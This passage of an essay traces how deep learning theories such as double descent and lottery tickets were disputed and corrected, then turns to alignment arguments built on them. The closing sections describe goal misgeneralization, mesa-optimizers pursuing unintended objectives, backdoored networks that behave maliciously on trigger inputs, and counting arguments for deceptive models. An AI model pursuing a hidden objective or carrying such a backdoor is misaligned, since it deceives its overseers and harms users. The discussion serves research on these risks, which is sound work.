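| 110 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Going from 50 to 90 examples more than triples the error without the penalty, but with the penalty each added example reduces it. They proved a matching result for model size in a setting where each model sees a random projection of a larger set of features. Hastie and colleagues found that when models lack some of the relevant features, a model with a tuned penalty does best at around p = n, where the unpenalized model does worst.

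The proofs need strong assumptions. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues constructed a case in which more data hurts even with the best ridge penalty, using unusually distributed features and a noise level that varies between examples. In their experiments, however, tuning the penalty also removed the peak from random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks.

So the peak is mostly a problem for unregularized models that fit noise. Belkin and colleagues had suggested that statisticians overlooked the curve partly because they almost always regularized flexible models. A penalty doesn't remove every advantage of size, though. In the case with a few hidden quantities, the best penalty for a very large model is zero, so fitting the training data exactly is optimal.

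### The prehistory

Belkin and colleagues had briefly discussed the curve's "historical absence" in their paper. In April 2020, Loog, Viering and colleagues replied that researchers had not overlooked the curve. Their reply, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, was a letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the journal that had published the paper.

In 1989 Vallet and colleagues trained minimum-norm linear classifiers on artificial data and found that the error peaked as they added examples. Opper and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to prove in 1990 that, in certain settings, performance improves on both sides of the point where the number of examples equals the number of parameters. In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of features and got curves on real data much like the later double descent curves. Skurichina and Duin had also shown that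 adding random features could improve a classifier at the peak.

Most of this work appeared in physics and pattern recognition, often under the name "peaking". Some of it plotted error against the amount of data, but the connection to double descent is still fairly clear because what matters is the ratio of examples to parameters. The early studies found no peak for linear support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) reports that later work did find double descent with a version of the loss that such machines use.

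Loog and colleagues wrote that the 2018 results went significantly beyond the linear classifier, to neural networks and random forests, and didn't accuse anyone of repeating old work. Belkin and colleagues replied in May with *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (2020), subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon". Belkin, Hsu and Xu make a similar distinction in a later version of their paper. They describe Loog's letter as focused on the "curious peak", while they were interested in why models far beyond the peak can be better than any model before it.

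*What causes the test error?* (2020) describes how the online machine learning community also searched in detail for early references and found more papers from 1989 to 1998. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*, a study of networks that learn from graphs, divides the credit fairly. It credits physicists with observing the phenomenon first and the later work with recognizing its importance for modern machine learning. The name and the claim of generality date from 2018, but the peak was almost thirty years old by then. Anyone who knew the older literature had less reason to think that deep learning had broken a law of statistics, because the same curve had appeared in linear classifiers.

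### Two ways of growing a model

Belkin and colleagues measured a model's capacity by counting its parameters. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argued that for trees, boosting and linear regression, this count combines two ways of making a model bigger.

The easiest case is decision trees, which sort examples into groups, called leaves, through a series of questions and predict the average label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow more leaves. A tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, so when it reached full size, they added parameters by averaging more and more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment on 10,000 MNIST digits but varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. As they added leaves, test error followed a U-shaped curve or leveled off, while averaging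 more trees only lowered it. The second descent began where the original experiment had switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and by switching earlier, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it.

The boosting experiment had the same structure. Boosting adds small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Belkin and colleagues added rounds of boosting until the training error was close to zero, then averaged several boosted models.

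Curth and colleagues separated two effects of adding features to a linear regression. They proved that with more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a procedure that first condenses the features into n combinations, where n is the number of examples, without using the labels, and then fits one coefficient to each combination. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, the model still fits only 100 coefficients, and the other features just improve the combinations. When they varied the two quantities separately, test error followed a U as the number of combinations grew and fell steadily as the number of surplus features grew. By alternating between the two, they produced curves with several peaks. They also got a second descent in models that never fitted their training data exactly, which shows that an exact fit isn't what causes it.

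They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. All of these methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number of parameters on new inputs is

n × average over new inputs of (sum of squared weights)

If a method averages the labels of the 5 most similar examples out of 100, each weight is 1/5 and the effective number of parameters is 100 × 5 × (1/5)² = 20. If it copies only the most similar example's label, the effective number is 100. In all three of Belkin and colleagues' experiments, the effective number stopped rising where the second descent began. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number, the curves became U-shaped.

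The decomposition into two kinds of growth is convincing, because the peak moved when each was changed separately. The folding is weaker evidence than it looks. In linear regression, a prediction's variance is the noise variance times the same sum of squared weights. In the worked example, the effective number of parameters is therefore 100 times the variance in the table, or about 1,000 at 90 features, 1,100 at 110 and 11 at 1,000. Plotting error against it is close to plotting error against variance, so one would expect the models near the peak to end up together at the far right. The folding does show that the curve doesn't conflict with the bias-variance tradeoff. But a researcher has to fit a model to know its effective number of parameters, so the measure can't be used to predict which size will do well.

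Replacing the parameter count with effective model complexity gives the opposite result. This measure keeps growing past the threshold, so test error plotted against it still descends twice. Whether double descent exists as a function of complexity therefore depends partly on how complexity is defined. It does exist as a function of the number of parameters, which is what an engineer chooses.

### Deep networks since 2023

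Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, calling them a natural next question. Their argument doesn't carry over directly, because Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks of every width by the same procedure, with no visible switch at the threshold. There could still be a hidden switch, as in linear regression. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) mentions a 2024 follow-up with a measure of how much a model's complexity differs between test and training inputs. Researchers have used this measure to study neural networks, but it hasn't settled whether deep double descent always reduces to a U-shaped curve.

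*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the peak comes from variance. It trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels randomized. With 20% label noise, the loss of individual networks showed the usual peak. A second method added noise to the training steps, so that each run kept moving among plausible settings of the weights, and averaged the predictions of eight such runs. The peak in the loss disappeared. The linear theory predicts this, because averaging reduces variance without changing bias, but the change in training method may also have contributed. The paper still describes the reasons for double descent as not fully understood.

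The double descent curve also depends on how researchers train the network, as the results on compression and lottery tickets did. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports that networks with one hidden layer showed no peak in MNIST test error before they could fit the data, and that their error fell with width after that. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), similar networks trained on part of MNIST improved between about 50 and 1,000 hidden neurons and then got worse. Those with 4,000 to 8,000 neurons had no training error but very large test errors. A network with 5,000 neurons improved slowly with longer training, and using a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 passes through the data lowered its test error and restored the expected curve. The second descent therefore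 doesn't guarantee that a larger network will do better, because training must also find a good solution.

For practical purposes, the peak may hardly matter. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that it generally doesn't appear in large scaling studies of language models and vision transformers. They suggest that regularization, whether explicit or through early stopping and SGD, explains its absence. Another possible reason, under Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis, is that a model that never comes close to fitting all of its training data stays below the threshold. In either case, making a language model larger is unlikely to produce the peak, and better performance from larger language models is not in itself evidence of a second descent.

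Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that explaining double descent for its own sake has little value and that the phenomenon is useful mainly as a test for broader theories. They also credit it with prompting useful work on memorization and on harmless overfitting. Their conclusion is reasonable, although they co-wrote the 2023 reinterpretation and so have a side in the dispute.

### Whether statistics had to change

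Belkin and colleagues made a fairly moderate claim. Their title describes the paper as reconciling modern practice with the bias-variance tradeoff, and they wrote that their curve "subsumes" the classical U-shaped one. But they also wrote that it marks the limits of classical analysis. By 2020, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues were saying that double descent had raised the question of whether to rethink generalization altogether.

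Double descent doesn't contradict the bias-variance formula, which is an identity that holds for any model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, explains that double descent mostly reflects variance that rises and then falls. Large models that do well don't violate worst-case bounds on test error either, because, as the review *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* notes, those bounds limit what could happen with any data and any training method. Wilson adds that Belkin and colleagues had also found double descent in random forests, which makes it a poor argument that deep learning is special.

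Double descent contradicted the rule of thumb that more parameters always mean more variance. Statisticians had good reasons to rely on this rule, since it is true below the interpolation threshold and they seldom fitted unregularized models above it. But many also taught it as a general law, and Belkin and colleagues were right that it isn't one.

Some authors now make the opposite mistake and treat the curve as an explanation, when it only describes how error changes with model size. An appendix to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), for example, presents double descent as explaining why deep networks perform well. That explanation has to come from the inductive bias of training, which is a preference for the minimum-norm solution in linear regression but is still an open question for deep networks.

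## How the claims spread and how long correction took

Critics publicly challenged each of the four theories within a year and a half of its first preprint. Working out which parts of each claim survived usually took much longer, and researchers still publish on flat minima and compression. Two shorter cases, batch normalization and emergent abilities, help explain the difference. Engineers used batch normalization for three years before anyone properly tested its inventors' explanation of why it worked. In the emergent abilities case, a striking result depended on how researchers scored the models.

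### A method that outlived its explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization in February 2015. For each neuron, the method takes the values in the current batch of examples and standardizes them:

normalized value = (value − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

Batch normalization rescales values inside a network to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a batch of training examples, so 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The network then multiplies each result by one learned number and adds another. With this change, an image network reached its earlier accuracy on ImageNet in a fourteenth of the training steps, and the method soon became standard.

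Ioffe and Szegedy proposed that batch normalization helps by reducing "internal covariate shift". Each layer learns from the outputs of the layer before it, and the distribution of those outputs keeps changing as the earlier weights change. Normalization was supposed to hold that distribution steady.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (May 2018) by reintroducing the shift. They added random noise after the normalization layers, with a mean and spread that changed at every training step, so the layers received less stable inputs than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained about as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and better than one with none. They argued that the method instead makes the loss surface smoother, so each gradient remains reliable over a longer step. Within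 days, Bjorck and colleagues had credited the larger learning rates that normalization allows. No single rival has gained as much support as the original explanation has lost, but the method still works, and ICML gave the 2015 paper its Test of Time award in 2025.

### A jump that depended on the metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, June 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities emerge this way, nobody could predict a larger model's abilities by extending the curve from smaller ones.

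Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in April 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten pieces of text and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its score is then p¹⁰. Steady improvement in p looks like a sudden leap in the score, which is 0.1% when p is 50%, 2.8% at 70%, 35% at 90% and 90% at 99%.

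"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reported that over 92% of the abilities described as emergent on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. When arithmetic answers received partial credit, the scores of GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. The paper also showed that choosing a strict metric could make image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

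Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could disguise gradual progress. A strict metric can still be the right one, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The critique undermined the inference that a jump in the score meant a jump inside the model. In March 2024, Du and colleagues proposed a narrower version of the claim. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their training loss fell below a certain level, even under metrics that give partial credit.

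### The six cases compared

The numbers in parentheses are months since the first public version.

| Claim | First public version | First public challenge | First narrowing or synthesis | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat minima generalize better | September 2016 | March 2017 (6) | October 2020 (49) | False as a general rule; training methods based on it often help |
| Networks compress, and this makes them generalize | March 2017 | By November 2017 (8) | March 2020 (36) | False as a general rule; some layers compress in some networks |
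| Large networks contain winning tickets | March 2018 | October 2018 (7) | March 2019 (12) | True of small networks; the version with rewinding holds more widely |
| Test error descends twice | December 2018 | April 2020 (16) | March 2019 (3) | The curve is real; tuned regularization often removes the peak |
| Batch normalization works by reducing covariate shift | February 2015 | May 2018 (39) | May 2018 (39) | Method in use; explanation largely rejected |
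| Abilities emerge suddenly with scale | June 2022 | April 2023 (10) | March 2024 (21) | Many jumps come from the metric; some thresholds may be real |

Several of these dates depend on what one counts. Flat minima go back to the 1990s and the peak in double descent to 1989, so those two histories could start much earlier. Tishby and Zaslavsky published the bottleneck theory of deep networks in March 2015, 32 months before the critique, but their paper had no experiments, so there was little to test. Saxe voiced a doubt in Quanta Magazine in September 2017, before the critique appeared. The October 2018 preprint on pruning did not include a direct comparison with lottery tickets until March 2019, twelve months after the first lottery ticket paper. For batch normalization, the same paper challenged the original explanation and proposed a replacement.

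The double descent row is out of order because, before anyone objected, two of the original authors and a third researcher had calculated when the second descent reaches a lower test error than the first. The later objection concerned the history of the idea.

Narrowing a claim for the first time also left much unsettled. Paul and colleagues explained how a ticket's mask works in 2022, more than four years after the first ticket paper. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested flatness on large modern networks in 2023, and Adilova and colleagues were still separating clustering from loss of information in June 2026.

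### What made correction fast

Shared code helped the critics of the bottleneck theory. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Adrian Colyer's blog post about the critique, reports that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had supplied their code. Nobody could therefore blame the critics' different result with ReLU on a faulty reconstruction.

Public review also helped the critique reach readers. Colyer, who had just praised the theory on his blog, learned of the critique when another researcher, Sathiya Keerthi, sent him the anonymous submission from OpenReview. One reader complained that writing about it broke the rules of blind review. Colyer answered that every submission was already on the site and that people had been discussing this one at length. Under closed review, his readers might have waited months to learn of the critique.

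Talks, press coverage and blog posts carried the bottleneck theory to people who never checked it. The publicity also made the theory worth a critic's time, so a less famous theory with the same flaw might have lasted longer.

Experiments that need little compute make correction possible but don't guarantee it. The first information bottleneck and lottery ticket experiments used small networks, while tests on ImageNet needed more compute and appeared later. But researchers could have run the noise test of batch normalization in 2015, because it needed only an ordinary image network. Batch normalization worked, so engineers had no practical reason to question the explanation for it.

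The authors' responses probably mattered too. Frankle and Carbin reported their own failures at high learning rates and published a narrower hypothesis within a year. Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv defended their theory. An invited physics talk in March 2018, *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, still described deep networks as "provably optimal universal learning machines" for a certain class of problems. With only two cases, we can't separate the effect of the authors' attitudes from the other differences between the disputes. The ticket dispute also had the advantage that both sides trusted the measurements.

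### The experimenters' regress

In 1985 the sociologist Harry Collins described what he called the experimenters' regress. The physicist Joseph Weber had reported detecting gravitational waves with large metal bars, and other physicists built detectors that found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. But a working detector is one that registers waves if there are any, and they disagreed about whether there were any. *Experimenter's Regress* (Voleti, 2021) quotes Collins as saying that "we don't know what the correct outcome is" until we have a good detector.

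The critics did not see compression in networks with ReLU. Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv took this as a sign of bad estimation, while the critics got the same result with two more estimators and took that as confirmation. Then a reader commented below Colyer's post that a new "scalable and optimal estimator" had confirmed the theory for ReLU.

If the measurement method drives the result, studies that use the same kind of method should tend to agree, and the table in Geiger's review suggests that they did. Of the 20 groups of experiments, eight used binning. Three of those found compression, five had mixed results, and none reported a complete absence of it. Among the other twelve, three found compression, four had mixed results, and five found none. This is the pattern one would expect if binning tends to produce apparent compression, but it is only suggestive because the groups also differed in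 the networks and data they used.

Collins thought that evidence alone could not end such a dispute. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed and argued that the gravitational-wave case was unusual, because in most experiments scientists can calibrate the instrument on a substitute signal that everyone accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists calibration among several ways to validate an instrument. Others include changing the object and checking for the predicted effect, and getting the same result from instruments that work on different principles.

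In the bottleneck dispute, estimates of mutual information could be checked against a known value. With 4,096 equally common input patterns, a network that keeps every pattern distinct holds exactly 12 bits throughout training, so an estimate that falls is wrong as a measure of mutual information. In 2021, Lorenzen and colleagues used networks that round their own activations, which allowed them to compute the information exactly. They conceded that they had "just moved the place where the discretization is applied", but rounding inside the network affects what the next layer receives, while binning afterward doesn't. Their measurements partly supported each side. Reaching this result took four years, even though they used the original task and tiny networks.

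Collins described a case where the regress causes no trouble. According to a quotation in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, a physicist who struggled to copy a laser never doubted that it ought to work and could always tell whether it was working. Test accuracy is like the laser, which is why the two sides in the ticket dispute argued only about what their numbers meant. Mutual information in a deterministic network is more like gravitational waves in 1970. Sharpness falls in between, because researchers can calculate it precisely but have many definitions to choose from.

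Vague terms cause a related problem, since critics can't refute a claim whose meaning isn't fixed. "Flat", "early in training" and the "critical region" of double descent were all vague in this way, and such vagueness is common. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 position papers, which argue for a view about the field, and found that only one stated explicitly what observation would undermine its position. Position papers are not theories of deep learning, but many of the people who write and review them work in the same field.

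### An older controversy

Correction can also go too far. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, was an early neural network with one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks can't compute some simple functions.

The best-known example of a function that a single neuron can't compute is "exactly one of two inputs is on". Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is on, so each weight must exceed t. Since t isn't negative, the sum of the weights also exceeds t, and the neuron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. A network with a second layer can compute this function.

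According to the official history, Minsky and Papert showed that progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that this reading came from the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules, whose proponents were trying to establish their own funding and authority. Researchers who knew the area had disagreed about how to interpret the results. Olazaran also notes that the field rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

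The proof was correct, but researchers disputed its scope, and by Olazaran's account institutions did much to settle that question. The recent disputes had less at stake, because engineers kept training deep networks whatever the theorists decided. But readers can still read too much into a negative result, for example by taking Dinh and colleagues' objection to existing definitions of sharpness as proof that flatness is irrelevant.

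### Citations after a refutation

Citation counts are a poor guide to whether a claim has held up. More than two years after the critique became public, Geiger counted over 700 citations of the 2017 bottleneck preprint. That count includes papers that cited the preprint to disagree with it.

Schaeffer and colleagues give two examples in which the correction stayed obscure. The first is a 2014 paper on Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers. It has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. The second is a well-known paper which argued that the tiny image changes that fool neural networks exploit real patterns in the data. A published critique of it has 2% as many citations.

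These figures don't show whether citations fell after the refutation. Testing that would take yearly counts and a comparison with similar papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy made such a comparison in 2021 for psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that later failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and the difference didn't shrink after the failure became public. Only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure. Machine learning may do better because its experiments are easier to repeat, but the Doc2Vec case gives little reason to expect that.

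Errors can also persist in the work built on them. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a formula from a 2020 OpenAI paper for how far a model's outputs shift when it generates several answers and keeps the best one. Later studies treated the formula as exact, but it was only an upper bound. As of 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had rechecked those studies.

### Alchemy and its critics

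In December 2017, a few weeks after the bottleneck critique appeared, Ali Rahimi accepted a Test of Time award at NeurIPS. He and Ben Recht had won it for a 2007 paper on random features, the kind of model in which Belkin and colleagues would report double descent in 2018. Rahimi said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had produced useful metals, dyes and glass, he said, but had also believed in false cures. He asked for simple experiments and theorems that would explain the field's methods, and gave batch normalization as an example of a method that everybody used and nobody understood.

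Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He said that useful inventions often come before the theory, as the telescope came before the theory of optics. He also warned that impatience with the lack of theory had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years despite good evidence that they worked.

Batch normalization supports both sides of the dispute between Rahimi and LeCun. Engineers were right to use it without waiting for a theory, as LeCun would say. But they also repeated an untested explanation for three years, and his argument does not justify that.

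Lipton and Steinhardt took up the complaint about explanations in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (July 2018). They criticized papers that fail to separate explanation from speculation, don't identify which change produced an improvement, use mathematics to impress, or borrow loaded words from ordinary language. One of their examples was internal covariate shift, which its inventors had described as established without saying how to measure it.

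### Whether the conferences have changed

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a more formal remedy, a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences. Experts would review critiques of published papers, and the criticized authors could take part. The proposal covers more than failed replications, because a result can be reproducible even when its interpretation is wrong, as in most of the disputes in the table.

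They argue that ordinary reviewing can't do this because finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes longer than the few weeks reviewers have. They also think public comments carry too little weight. One of them reports showing in a public comment that an ICLR 2025 submission had suppressed contradictory evidence. According to this critic, the area chair rejected the paper, but someone overruled the decision, and ICLR selected the paper for special attention.

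NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers, but none of the three main conferences appears to have adopted it by December 2026. They have taken smaller steps, such as the reproducibility track and the "Negative Results" label that NeurIPS introduced in 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment and requires submissions to concern claims published since 2025. The papers appear in a journal, *TMLR*, instead of the conference's proceedings. ICLR has a track for blog posts, which may point out shortcomings in past work. Accepted posts were presented at the 2025 conference, according to ICLR's call for 2026.

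*A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals* (Li, 2025) describes serious errors in the proofs of two published papers and proposes a similar track on arXiv.

It is unclear how much such a track would have sped up the famous disputes. ICML published the critique by Dinh and colleagues, and ICLR published those by Saxe and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. The paper on emergent abilities won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, as the random-label paper had at ICLR. Critics of a famous and general claim can evidently do well, but someone who finds a badly tuned baseline in an ordinary paper is rewarded less, and a new track would probably help most there. Conference organizers can also revise their judgments. NeurIPS rejected the lottery ticket paper in 2018 and now lists it as a model for its main track.

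### Why benchmarks don't settle explanations

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) offers a broader reason why methods spread faster than explanations get tested. It uses interviews, archives and publication data to trace how AI research came to judge progress by benchmarks, which are standard datasets with an agreed metric. Early AI researchers had many theories and no common way to compare them. After disappointment led to funding cuts in the 1980s, the US government pushed the field toward measurable tasks.

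Koch and Peterson call this formal evaluation. It is centralized, judges work by one or a few values instead of many, and gives a clear answer quickly. Organic evaluation is older and slower. Scientists weigh a claim by its accuracy, simplicity, significance and usefulness, and gradually adopt or ignore it. Formal evaluation requires standardized measurement, which Koch and Peterson connect with Collins, because scientists have less to argue about when they agree on an instrument.

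Their distinction fits the timeline. A benchmark showed almost immediately that batch normalization sped up training. But no benchmark score depended on whether covariate shift was the reason, so that question was left to organic evaluation, which took 39 months. Similarly, engineers could adopt sharpness-aware training for its accuracy while theorists kept arguing about flatness.

Agreeing on a way to measure something can end an argument about methods without showing that the chosen method is right. Researchers agreed on how to score the BIG-bench tasks, but the scoring produced many of the apparent jumps in performance. Scoring also mattered for theories of generalization. Flatness predicted generalization well in Jiang and colleagues' averages, but not in the worst cases that Dziugaite and colleagues examined.

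### What the selected cases can't show

We cannot use these six cases to estimate how often deep learning theories fail, because researchers remember them for being contested. The six cases leave out sound theories that nobody attacked and wrong theories that nobody checked. Schaeffer and colleagues were looking for failures, so the cases they collected have the same bias.

The selection also makes correction look faster than it is. The median time to the first challenge in the table is 9 months. If there were also four equally wrong claims that nobody ever challenged, the median for all ten would be more than two years. Nothing in the table rules out four such claims, or many more.

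A fairer study would choose its papers before anyone knew how their claims would hold up, and would follow each one whether or not critics appeared. It could, for example, include every paper that won an award at these conferences between 2015 and 2020. The cases here support narrower conclusions, that a method can succeed while its explanation fails and that an instrument can create the effect it is supposed to measure. The details of each dispute make it plausible that shared code, public review and candid authors mattered, but six hand-picked cases can't show how much.

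## Alignment arguments built on theories of training, 2019 to 2026

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including in situations that their training didn't cover. Langosco and colleagues showed how this can fail in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Both strategies earned the same reward, so the training method's inductive bias determined which one the agent learned.

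Many different goals could lead a more capable system to behave the same way in training, so forecasts of what it will do afterward depend on which goals training tends to select. From 2019, alignment writers tried to work this out using double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis, while researchers were still disputing both.

### Double descent and simple models

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for the case where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Such a model searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. One reason to expect such models is that an optimizer is compact, since a single search procedure can replace a long list of rules.

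Hubinger argued that compactness would still matter in huge networks with room for any number of rules, which wasn't obvious. His *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019) introduced alignment researchers to double descent on the day Nakkiran and colleagues released their paper. About two weeks later, his *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) explained why double descent was relevant.

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which weights each hypothesis, and enough data outweighs almost any prior. Some people inferred that inductive bias would stop mattering as datasets and models grew. Hubinger replied that past the interpolation threshold, small and large networks all fit the training data perfectly, so the larger ones must do better on new data because of the bias. If SGD's bias is roughly toward simplicity, the larger networks are finding simpler functions, and scaling up would not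 remove the pressure toward compact solutions such as optimizers.

The argument from double descent requires networks that train until they fit their data exactly. A commenter called samsamoa objected that engineers normally stop earlier, which removes the peak in test error. Large language models don't generally show the peak either, so double descent is weak evidence about them. Other work supports part of the argument's conclusion. Mingard and colleagues later measured a bias toward simple functions in small networks, and Wilson reports that larger networks often compress better than smaller ones.

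The step from simple functions to optimizers is the weakest. Another commenter noted that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe, and that a function can be one without the other. A penalty on large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. In linear regression, the second descent comes from a preference for small coefficients, which is closer to smoothness, but the argument about optimizers is about description length.

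Another comment questioned whether optimizers are compact inside a network. Optimizers are short as computer code because they repeat the same step, but an ordinary network needs separate weights for each repetition. This objection is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, because the model reuses the same weights for every new word.

In the discussion, Hubinger narrowed his claim to networks that fit the same dataset perfectly. He also conceded that larger networks probably don't literally have shorter descriptions, because their weights contain a lot of noise. His claim was about their "essential complexity", but he didn't say how to measure it.

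In his earlier post, Hubinger had also suggested a cause of double descent, which he labeled speculation. He proposed that near the threshold SGD has to use the whole network to fit the data, while in a larger network it can concentrate on the winning tickets. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) points out that this explanation works only if SGD does find and train winning tickets, which Frankle and Carbin hadn't tested. On flat minima, Hubinger's post first stated that Dinh and colleagues had called the idea into question. He later added "Maybe not" and linked to a comment explaining why. The correction was fair, since Dinh and colleagues had refuted particular definitions of sharpness.

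### Tickets present from the start

In April 2021, John Wentworth proposed a replacement for the lottery ticket hypothesis in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. He began with a popular summary of the hypothesis, that a randomly initialized network already contains a subnetwork that is decent at the task, and that training strengthens this subnetwork and suppresses the rest. He doubted that this was true for tasks as complicated as recognizing dogs, because there are far too many possible functions for a random network to include the right one by chance.

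Wentworth suggested that the tickets are instead small changes to all the weights at once. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights and Δ for the change, the network's output is approximately

f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Δ · ∇f(θ₀)

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. For the toy network that learned distances from zero, with its starting weights of 1 and 0.5, the approximate output for the input 2 is 1 + Δ₁ + 2Δ₂. The right answer is 2, so any change with Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ = 1 is a winning ticket. The smallest is 0.2 and 0.4, which really gives 2.16. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move so little that this error almost vanishes.

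On this view, the starting weights determine the whole set of tickets, and SGD picks more or less at random among those that fit the data. Wentworth relied on research, including an earlier study by Mingard and colleagues, showing that the approximation works well for large networks.

However, the approximation fails for many networks that engineers use. If outputs changed in proportion to changes in the weights, averaging the weights of two networks that fit the data would give a third that also fits it. But Frankle and colleagues had already found high error at weights between those of trained copies of the same standard image network. A commenter on Wentworth's post cited their paper, though as evidence against the original hypothesis, and pointed out that the popular summary went beyond what Frankle and Carbin had tested. Another reader proposed testing the approximation directly by solving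 the approximate equations once and comparing the result with ordinary training.

When others pointed to supermasks, untrained subnetworks that already do much better than chance, Wentworth replied that such a subnetwork detects nothing until someone disconnects the rest of the network, so nothing would lead SGD to strengthen it. With enough spare connections, a mask can isolate any circuit, but it would be odd to say that every circuit is already present.

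That distinction matters for an argument by Abram Demski in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021). Suppose developers train a network on harmless data. An attacker could design a different training set that makes the same network behave identically on the harmless data but maliciously on certain other inputs. Security researchers have built such backdoors. If training only selects tickets that already exist, the ticket for the malicious behavior is there before the harmless training begins. Harmless training would not select against it, because it performs well on the harmless data. Developers might therefore end up with the malicious network by accident.

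Demski had first devised this as an objection to strong versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because he found the conclusion silly, but he had since become less sure. One commenter replied that the ticket might become malicious only through the attacker's training, just as a person who could perhaps be brainwashed into attacking people on hearing a codeword isn't dangerous now. Demski agreed that this fitted the original hypothesis, but thought it fitted Wentworth's version less well.

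Demski's argument depends on tickets that already behave in a particular way, while Frankle and Carbin's tickets only trained well. Later theorems guarantee that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork for almost any function, presumably including malicious ones, but not that SGD will find it. The argument therefore lost its main premise. His more modest point is still sound. Some safety proposals are meant to show that training will keep an honest model honest, but they are incomplete without a reason to believe that the model starts out honest.

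Part of the trouble was that people used "lottery ticket hypothesis" for both the tested hypothesis and the untested conjecture about SGD, as Alex Flint observed in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021). The conjecture was more interesting for alignment, and Flint kept to the common usage despite the difference. Machine learning researchers did this too. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* notes that they often use the lottery metaphor to explain why large networks are needed, although it comes from pruning experiments. *It's not a lottery, it's a race* (2026) distinguishes the two claims.

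### Counting possible schemers

According to a reader's summary of Demski's argument, which Flint quoted, training discards every ticket that scores less than perfectly and picks one of the rest at random, so if deceptive tickets outnumber honest ones, we should expect deception. This is a counting argument, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes as inferring that an outcome is likely because there are many more ways for it to happen.

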